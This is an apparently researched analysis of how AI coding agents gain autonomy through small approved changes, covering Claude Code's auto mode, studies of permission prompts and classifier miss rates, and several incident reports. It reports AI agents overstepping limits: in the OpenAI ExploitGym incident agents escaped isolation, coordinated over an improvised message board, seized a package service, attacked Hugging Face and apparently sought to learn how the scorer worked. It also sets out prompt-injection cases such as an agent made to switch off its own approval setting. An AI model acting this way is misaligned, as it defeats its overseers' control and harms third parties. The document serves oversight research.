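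Anthropic loosened or removed some limits on delegation within weeks of introducing them. Claude can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which may in turn create more. On 17 July, Anthropic capped the number at 200 per session to stop runaway delegation. On 21 July, it prevented subagents from creating further subagents by default and allowed only 20 to run at once. On 24 July, it permitted three levels of delegation. On 7 August, it removed the cap of 200 because long sessions were being refused new agents, but kept the other two limits. Each decision has a plausible reason, but a reviewer who looked only at the August change might not know that Anthropic had introduced the cap three weeks earlier as a safeguard.

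These reversals are good evidence that autonomy sometimes decreases. But most concerned particular files, unattended runs or unusual settings, and none restored permission prompts as the default for ordinary interactive sessions.

### Other increments in the same months

While auto mode was becoming the default, Anthropic also expanded what Claude could do in the background. From 1 July, subagents ran in the background by default. Background agents that finished a programming task also began saving their changes to a shared server and proposing them for inclusion in the project, instead of stopping to ask. In August, Anthropic limited these proposals to tasks that called for one.

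Scheduled tasks gained autonomy in two steps. From 17 September, they could update Claude's previously published web pages without asking. Updating a public page still required approval, as did publishing any page for the first time. On 6 October, Anthropic let them publish new pages without approval too, if only the user could see them. By contrast, Claude's memory in the workplace chat service Slack became more limited on 10 September. Claude no longer recalled notes from one public channel in another, though notes for the whole workspace stayed shared.

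Some of these changes affected how other features worked. Claude can operate the Chrome browser through an extension that has its own check for each website. On 17 September, Anthropic made auto mode skip this check for actions the classifier had approved. This fixed an error that appeared when one web page redirected to another, but it left those actions with one check instead of two.

Auto mode respects instructions such as "don't push", but the classifier finds them by rereading the conversation. Anthropic warns that an instruction can be lost when Claude Code compacts a long conversation, replacing earlier messages with a summary to save space. In October, the company added automatic compaction of long conversations that have been idle for about 54 minutes, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation when the user returned. As a side effect, a restriction may now disappear from a conversation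 while the user is away. The added risk may be small, because the summary might preserve the restriction and long conversations were already being compacted before October. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

The most notable interaction involves mods, which are plugins that change how Claude Code behaves. Anthropic introduced them on 1 October. Claude can write mods during a session, and Claude Code at first asked the user before turning them on. On 9 November, Anthropic removed this question in auto mode and in the mode that skips all checks. It also stopped showing permission prompts for actions that mods take, even where the user had written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action still apply.

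An exception for auto mode would have affected relatively few people in March, when only Team customers who had opted in could use it. By November, most interactive sessions ran in auto mode unless someone chose another mode. An exception made after a feature becomes the default affects far more people, and a reviewer who judges the exception by its wording could easily miss this.

For someone on an individual plan who never changed a setting, the differences between the beginning of July and 10 November include the following:

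| | Beginning of July | 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves most shell commands | The user | The classifier |
| Messages between separate Claude Code sessions | Not available | Available, including between the user's computers, with review by the classifier |
| What happens when a usage limit resets | The user has to restart the work | Claude continues automatically |
| Mods that Claude writes | Did not exist | Turn on without asking |
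| A project's own settings file that switches off all prompts | Could take effect | Has no effect |

The table does not show that the November version is riskier, because the last row is a reduction in autonomy and the classifier may catch more dangerous commands than the user did. A cumulative review would still start from this kind of comparison, and an outsider has to read more than a hundred separate updates to assemble it.

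## Measurements and experiments: what happens when people stop approving each action

Changelogs show when auto mode became the default, but not how carefully people had been reviewing Claude Code's actions before then. Anthropic has published usage figures and test results on this question, and a few outside researchers have run their own studies.

### How users extend an agent's autonomy themselves

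Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. In March, Anthropic put the figure at 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% if the two figures are comparable. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 were for harmless commands. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably routine, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This comparison is only suggestive, because people may reject a plan as a matter of taste but rarely have such preferences about routine commands, such as listing the files in a folder.

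Users' settings are harder to explain away. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any command without asking. 62% of users had either bypassed all the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

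These increases in autonomy came from users changing their permissions, not from a release. A user clicks "don't ask again" because the command on the screen is harmless, but the permission also covers later commands the user has not seen. A reviewer who tested a new feature with the original settings would be testing a setup that about half of the product's command-line users no longer had.

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that experienced users turn on full auto-approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of them, while those at 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using the product several times a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, which would explain part of the rise.

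Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is a fair objection to treating approval as the only form of oversight. However, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interruptions like these mostly steer the work, while stopping a harmful deletion requires someone to be watching at the moment it happens.

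People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. A model produced these estimates, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement. The stakes usually seem low, since only 0.8% of actions in the same data appeared irreversible.

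### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Usage data cannot distinguish careful approval of safe commands from careless approval of dangerous ones, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands did not run, even when testers approved them. Anthropic also checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

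The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full two-by-two table of their decisions.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows how much a person would add as a second check. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six cases is a small sample, but the difference suggests that commands the classifier misses are also harder for people to recognise. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

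Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50 prompts. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

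The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful, because they knew they were being evaluated. The study also counted only the dangerous commands that testers caught, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100% without finishing any work. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of these problems to explain easily. It is strong evidence that routine permission prompts, as Claude Code presented them, gave little protection against an occasional dangerous command.

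### Other tests of auto mode

The results in March were less favourable to the classifier. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about 9, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. People had therefore stopped some of these actions themselves, and the collection could not include actions that nobody noticed.

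The classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones in a separate sample of 10,000. Adding the slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. The miss rate is therefore partly a result of Anthropic's product decision, which may be a sensible choice if people would switch off a check that kept interfering.

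For its August announcement, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

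These figures come from real work, but users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but verifies every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if both forms of approval work equally well, because more of those sessions involve systems where serious harm is possible.

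The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, reversing the order. Anthropic did not report the flagging rates with its results, and the actual rates could equally make auto mode look better.

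Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode's classifier, and then tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are a better test because Anthropic had worked on the shared ones. If the original classifier had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new miss rate on them would be nearly 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%).

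Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With all checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or two times in 2,160 if each of three models faced all 720 attempts. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the test is much better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the current ones might succeed more often.

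The same test offers better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its automated reviewer on, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current success rate may differ.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. However, the published results from Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs include no human reviewers, so they cannot support this comparison. The evidence for it comes from the paid testers and the flagged sessions.

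### Evidence from independent researchers

All the results above come from Anthropic or from companies working with it. Independent evidence is thinner.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's aim was clear, but the instructions left open how much the agent could touch or how risky the job was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. The classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts the 17% that Anthropic reported, because the tasks were very different. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. But auto mode's miss rates on four sets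 of tasks were 7%, 11%, 17% and 81%, so a reviewer cannot assume that any one of them will hold for a new use.

Willison (2026), who had earlier described the lethal trifecta, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time.

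Other work points to weaknesses in permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Permission to run a setup script looks routine, but it covers whatever code the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, advises teams to treat code review and action approval as separate checks. It hypothesises, but does not establish, that developers look less closely at requests as they accumulate in a session.

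People do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The comparison is loose, because some people might want a lounge pass, unlike a destroyed database. But supervision was also easier than on a typical day with a programming agent, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert.

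Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. A third group, which first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, blocked only 39.6% (97 of 245). These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked them about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so a developer who surveyed its customers would probably not learn that their supervision had weakened.

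If reviewers tire, asking them for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues this from a model, not an experiment on people. The tester study supplies numbers for an illustration. Suppose a session contains one dangerous action. If the agent asks about everything, the user sees that action after dozens of other prompts and has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If the agent asks only about a few actions that look risky, and these include the dangerous one 70% of the time, a fresh user stops it in 17% of those cases, or about 12% overall. The user is then more than twice as likely to stop the dangerous action, provided that the number of prompts causes the drop from 17% to 5%.

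### The average user as the standard

Anthropic tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. By the summer of 2026, that user approved nearly everything and quite possibly had a rule that let most commands through without a prompt. Manual approval had weakened to this level over months of heavy use, without anyone deciding that it was safe enough. Auto mode's success against this baseline shows that the new check is better than the one it replaced, but not that the agent's total autonomy is acceptable. The baseline shift discussed earlier in connection with releases can also happen because people pay less attention, even if the software stays the same.

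The tester study only partially supports this objection. Testers who had seen few prompts caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, so auto mode would also have done better than a user who was not yet tired. A more demanding standard would be manual review done well, with few prompts and plain descriptions of what each action will do, but Anthropic did not test this condition. It also did not set a limit on acceptable serious harm, which auto mode could have exceeded no matter how badly people performed.

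Anthropic can reply that many users would not have reviewed actions carefully without auto mode. A quarter of sessions started with no checks, and many other users had rules that made the prompts nearly irrelevant. For these people, a classifier that misses 11% or even 17% of dangerous actions is much better than nothing. If developers insist on careful review that users refuse to do, the result may be less safe, and this is a good reason to offer auto mode.

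It is a weaker reason to make auto mode the default. Users who had set their sessions to start without checks would have gained most from the change, but they kept their old setting. The change did help users who had stayed in manual mode but written very broad rules, because auto mode suspends those rules. The remaining users still saw prompts for most commands, so for them the case for the new default depends on how well they had been reading those prompts.

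### A lower rate and a larger total

Even if auto mode causes less harm per session, total harm can grow as people use agents more. Of 10,000 flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3%, or 630, would contain serious unrequested harm. In auto mode, the rate is 2.4%, or 240 sessions. The number of harmful sessions in auto mode would reach 630 if flagged sessions grew to 26,250, about 2.6 times as many. This assumes that the additional sessions involve similar work and that the safety systems flag them equally often.

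Growth on this scale is quite possible. Before auto mode existed, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's February study. A later Anthropic report found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic also says that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers propose about 25% more code changes. Twice as many users, each doing 25% more, would mean 2.5 times as much use, which would cancel nearly all of the improvement.

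Much of this growth would have happened without auto mode, and under manual approval those extra sessions would have carried the higher rate of serious harm. If use doubles for unrelated reasons, 20,000 flagged sessions contain 1,260 cases of serious harm with manual approval and 480 with auto mode. Auto mode would be the worse choice only if the switch itself multiplied use by more than about 2.6, far more than a 25% increase. The threshold is higher still in the tester study, where people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for the totals to match. On this evidence, a company choosing between the two can reasonably prefer auto mode. But a company that wants to know whether its agents do more damage now than a year ago has to count all the growth, whatever caused it.

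Sessions may also become riskier as they get longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If a session contains twice as many actions and each is as risky as before, a 2.4% chance of serious harm per session rises to about 4.7%. Running 1.3 times as many sessions would then be enough to bring the total risk back to its old level.

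## Incident and vulnerability reports: harm from features that were safe separately

Vulnerability and incident reports sometimes show which earlier decisions a real failure depended on. Usage figures and staged tests don't show this, though they do show how often a check fails. A vulnerability report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, often before anyone has, and an incident report describes something that has already happened. Many vulnerabilities get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue.

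To support the claim about small approved steps, a report has to show more than several features contributing to one failure. The cases here have one of three grades:

1. Accumulation. The developer added the features at different times, and a later addition made an earlier decision dangerous.
2. Combination. The harm needed two or more features or conditions together, but the record does not show that the developer approved them one after another.
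3. Neither. A single feature or an ordinary bug explains the harm.

| Case | What combined | What is known about the order | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, data exposure | Access to company data, email from outsiders, links that can carry data out | No separate dates | Combination |
| GitHub Copilot, auto-approval | Edits saved before review, a setting that approves every tool | Agent preview in February 2025, setting in April | Combination |
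| GitHub Copilot, web pages | File reading without a prompt, a web tool, a list of trusted sites | Web tool in April 2025, list undated | Combination |
| Claude Cowork | A gap in network limits, access to the user's folders | Gap reported in 2025, folder access in January 2026 | Accumulation |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Reduced safeguards, a shared service, many persistent agents, limited monitoring | Mostly undated | Combination |

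Only one of the five reaches the first grade. None has the third, because only cases with several interacting features were candidates.

### Company data and outside email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can draw on a company's email, Teams chats and internal documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak. Text in an outsider's email could lead the assistant to put private data in a link to the outsider's server. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw as a case of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A fix had been released by the time he wrote about it in June.

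Each permission made sense separately. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says Microsoft built Copilot to follow strict permission models. Someone reviewing data access would check whether the user may open a file. Separately, anyone may email that user. The researchers objected to connecting the two, because a message from someone with no privileges should not be able to reach privileged data through the model.

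Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. TechRepublic describes the broad data access as part of Copilot's design, not as a later addition, so the case shows risk from a combination of features but not from adding them gradually.

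### An agent that could change its own settings

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant. Its agent mode in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can edit files and run commands. Microsoft introduced agent mode as a preview in February 2025, according to heise online's *Visual Studio Code 1.99 makes Next Edit Suggestions generally available*, and GitHub (2025) announced on 3 April that it had reached the standard edition. The same version also added a tool that fetches web pages and an experimental setting that approves every tool automatically, according to Visual Studio Code's release notes, *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025). The notes warn that users who turn the setting on lose the chance to cancel destructive actions.

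As a safeguard, the editor showed the user each file edit and let them keep or undo it. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent saved each change before this review, so that it could work through several files step by step. The auto-approval setting was in a file that the agent could edit, so hidden instructions in something the agent read could get it to turn off its own permission prompts before the user had reviewed the change. This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773.

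A reviewer of the auto-approval setting would have seen an option that users had to choose, with a clear warning. That made the setting safe only if the agent could not change it. A reviewer of file editing would have seen that the user could view and undo every change, which was enough only if nothing acted on a change before the user had seen it. Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers who reported the flaw, advises security reviewers in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* to always check whether an agent can modify its own configuration.

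Following that advice doesn't require an old version for comparison. The setting arrived in the same release that brought agent mode to the standard edition, so testing that release as a whole could have exposed the problem. Outsiders found it fairly quickly. Rehberger and Markus Vervier, of Persistent Security, each reported a version of it, and GitHub's own examples date from late May, about eight weeks after the release. The two months between the preview and the setting are weak evidence of accumulation, and a thorough marginal review would probably have caught the problem.

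GitHub also found a flaw in the web tool. The tool asked for approval before visiting a site unless the site was on the editor's list of trusted domains, which the developers had created to secure a different function. The program that checked addresses against the list also had a bug, so some untrusted sites passed. GitHub separated the tool from the list and made it ask before visiting any new address. Risk could plausibly accumulate when a list like this is reused, because an approval given for one purpose is applied to another. But GitHub does not say in its account when the list was approved or whether anyone reconsidered it for the agent.

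On 7 August, five days before the CVE record appeared, GitHub (2025) announced a release that consolidated the settings for auto-approving terminal commands and improved support for long-running tasks. In September, GitHub (2025) announced that agent mode would ask before changing certain sensitive files, but *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, from the Visual Studio Code documentation, warns that auto-approval modes can bypass this check. The new safeguard is another permission prompt, so reviewers of a future auto-approval mode would need to know which earlier fixes rely on prompts.

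### A known flaw in a product with wider access

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, released as a research preview in January 2026. Users can give it access to folders on their computers. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can connect to only a short list of internet addresses. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list helps protect users against data theft, but that it included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork send a user's files to someone else's account without asking for approval at any point.

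Anthropic knew about the flaw before Cowork existed, according to two sources that disagree about which product it was first found in. According to PromptArmor, Rehberger had already reported it in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the original flaw in Claude Code, in October 2025.

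Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* explains that injected instructions that would leak a conversation from a chatbot can, in Cowork, take files, run commands, send messages as the user and schedule themselves to repeat. A reviewer could reasonably have given the original report a low priority if the likely loss was one conversation, and a later reviewer of Cowork could have been reassured by a virtual machine and network limits that Anthropic already used elsewhere. Folder access undermined both judgements, so this case gets the first grade.

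PromptArmor benefits from finding such flaws because it sells a service that monitors companies' AI suppliers, and it demonstrated this one without identifying any real victims. Anthropic had warned users that Cowork carried unique risks and advised them not to give it access to sensitive files. Anthropic's reviewers may have seen the combined risk and accepted it. If so, the disagreement is about whether a warning was enough. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that Anthropic built the product in about a week and a half, which would have left little time to revisit older decisions.

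A developer could catch this kind of accumulation without a full cumulative review by keeping a list of known flaws it has decided not to fix, with the reason for each decision, and rereading the list whenever a product gains new access.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents and meant to keep them off the public internet. Some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation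 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had also meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Several conditions came together:

| Condition | Reason for it | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers off and fewer refusals | To measure the models' full ability | Yes |
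| One package service and login shared by many agents | To supply software without direct internet access | Yes |
| Very long working time | To measure the models' full ability | Yes |
| A research model trained for persistence and teamwork | To study these abilities | Yes |
| Tasks that may have no solution | Faults in the benchmark | No |
| Little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research runs | Monitoring had concentrated on internal coding | Unclear |

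In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. That decision was easier to defend if the agents were isolated, but their isolation depended partly on the package service, whose restrictions OpenAI had set according to its understanding of the threat at the time. If different people approved these two decisions, each approval could have relied on a protection that the other weakened. This is an inference from the design, because OpenAI's technical report does not describe the reviews, including who approved each decision and when.

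There is better evidence that the conditions mattered together. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board were ones no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and scaffolding from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same tasks. These are all OpenAI's own findings, and it described some of its safeguard tests as preliminary. The findings still suggest that the outcome depended on more than the models' ability.

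Warnings had built up over several weeks:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new research runs and blocked the weak points it had found.
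- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Agents reached the internet again early the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July.

When OpenAI made the July repairs, the managers responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Staff treated each signal as a separate problem, much as reviewers assess releases one at a time. Someone who had put the May, June and July findings together would have seen that agents were repeatedly finding ways around their isolation and sharing the results. This failure to connect the warnings does not show that OpenAI had raised the agents' autonomy in separately approved steps.

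OpenAI comes close to describing creeping change when it says that security gaps can arise from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", but this is a remark about production systems in general, not a finding about the incident. METR could not determine whether the incident arose this way, because OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so METR did not examine how the testing arrangements had developed. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reported that no important redaction went unexplained. The incident is therefore strong evidence of a dangerous combination, but it does not show whether that combination developed through a series of separate approvals.

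### Rates, near misses and harmless combinations

These reports cannot show how often combined features cause harm. The public record of CVE-2025-53773, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists an affected product and describes the possible technical impact as total, with no known exploitation. It does not include how many people used agent mode or how often it ran without trouble. The Cloud Security Alliance cites Anthropic's estimate that about 1% of injection attacks on Cowork succeed despite its defences, but the number of thefts also depends on how often attackers try.

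Near misses are even harder to count. OpenAI published the warnings from May and June as background to the July attack, and outsiders might never have learned of them otherwise. The same investigation found that agents had planted a harmful copy of a trusted software image in OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it. If the agents had done only this, OpenAI might have fixed the problem internally without disclosing it.

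People don't write incident reports about combinations that work safely, so these cases have the same selection problem as the plant accidents. Many developers presumably use file editing, web access and auto-approval together for months without serious harm. Security researchers also look for surprising interactions, so these are probably more common in published reports than among failures in general.

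Even the basic account of an incident can change. OpenAI's first disclosure said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR later concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An early report may be wrong about which features mattered, and correcting it could change the case's grade.

METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To tell whether harm came from permissions accumulating over time or from a particular combination of them, investigators would also need to know when each relevant permission was granted, why it was approved and which safeguards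 the approval assumed.

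## What the safety frameworks of AI developers count as a reason to review again

A frontier safety framework determines which changes a developer must examine for severe risks. Whether anyone adds up small increases in autonomy depends partly on what triggers a new review and what reviewers compare.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's approach has changed more. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a rule for accumulated changes, but version 3.4 (July 2026) does not. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that developers can follow to show they meet certain duties under the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta declined.

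| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A new frontier model, an agent that advances the frontier, or a change in deployment that makes an earlier report inapplicable | A model notably more capable than the last one to have a full assessment | The calendar, a significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
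| What reviewers assess | The model, and its safeguards in the planned deployment | The model, including what it can do with scaffolding | All public models and some internal ones, with their safeguards | The model, including its tools and the systems that use it |
| Whether small changes add up | No explicit rule | Yes | Only through the periodic report | No explicit rule |
| Whether time alone is enough | No | In practice, after six months | Yes, every three to six months | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
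| Reference version | The existing reports | The last model to have a full assessment | The previous report, for changes in safeguards | The last report to the regulator |

### When new features count

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Section 3.2 applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

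1. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.
2. Any agentic system, including a significant internal one, that substantially advances the capability frontier.
3. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, that makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable".
4. An incremental update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

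The third example matters most for autonomy because it can apply even when the model stays the same. It also implies that, to decide whether an old report still applies, reviewers have to compare the current product with the one in the report, not with last month's version. The FDA's rule for modified medical devices is similar, but the FDA also tells manufacturers to consider the cumulative effect of their changes, and section 3.2 does not. A team that assessed memory in March and background execution in May could decide each time that the change was not significant. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but only after someone notices that a case is unclear.

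Whether new releases call for another review also depends on the arguments in the earlier report. OpenAI lists several that a report can use to show that a model will not cause severe harm by itself. One is that the system's design and permissions deny the model the output channels or the means to persist that it would need. Another is that AI and human oversight reliably stops harmful actions. Adding memory or a tool that sends email weakens the first argument, and auto-approval weakens the second. These releases should trigger a new review if the report relied on those arguments, but the report might still look valid if it relied only on evidence that the model follows instructions well.

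OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. This saves effort when conditions are the same, but it can go wrong when they differ, as happened with Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading.

An earlier version of the framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a separate category. Version 2 still tracks self-improvement, but OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research because it considered the threat models too immature. Long-range autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, rather than how much a product allows the model to do. A model with High capability in another category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, so the review still addresses autonomy indirectly.

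Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets narrower grounds for another review. It provides for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally, and another when a later version is materially more capable. Wider permissions alone do not necessarily make a model materially more capable, so they may not prompt a new assessment.

For capability, though, OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines. For its High threshold on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and for its self-improvement thresholds it uses a 2024 baseline. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic compared models with the online resources of 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. This counts against the claim that developers look only at the previous version. Neither company's thresholds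 include a similar baseline for permissions, although one would be easy to write down, such as an agent that asks before every action.

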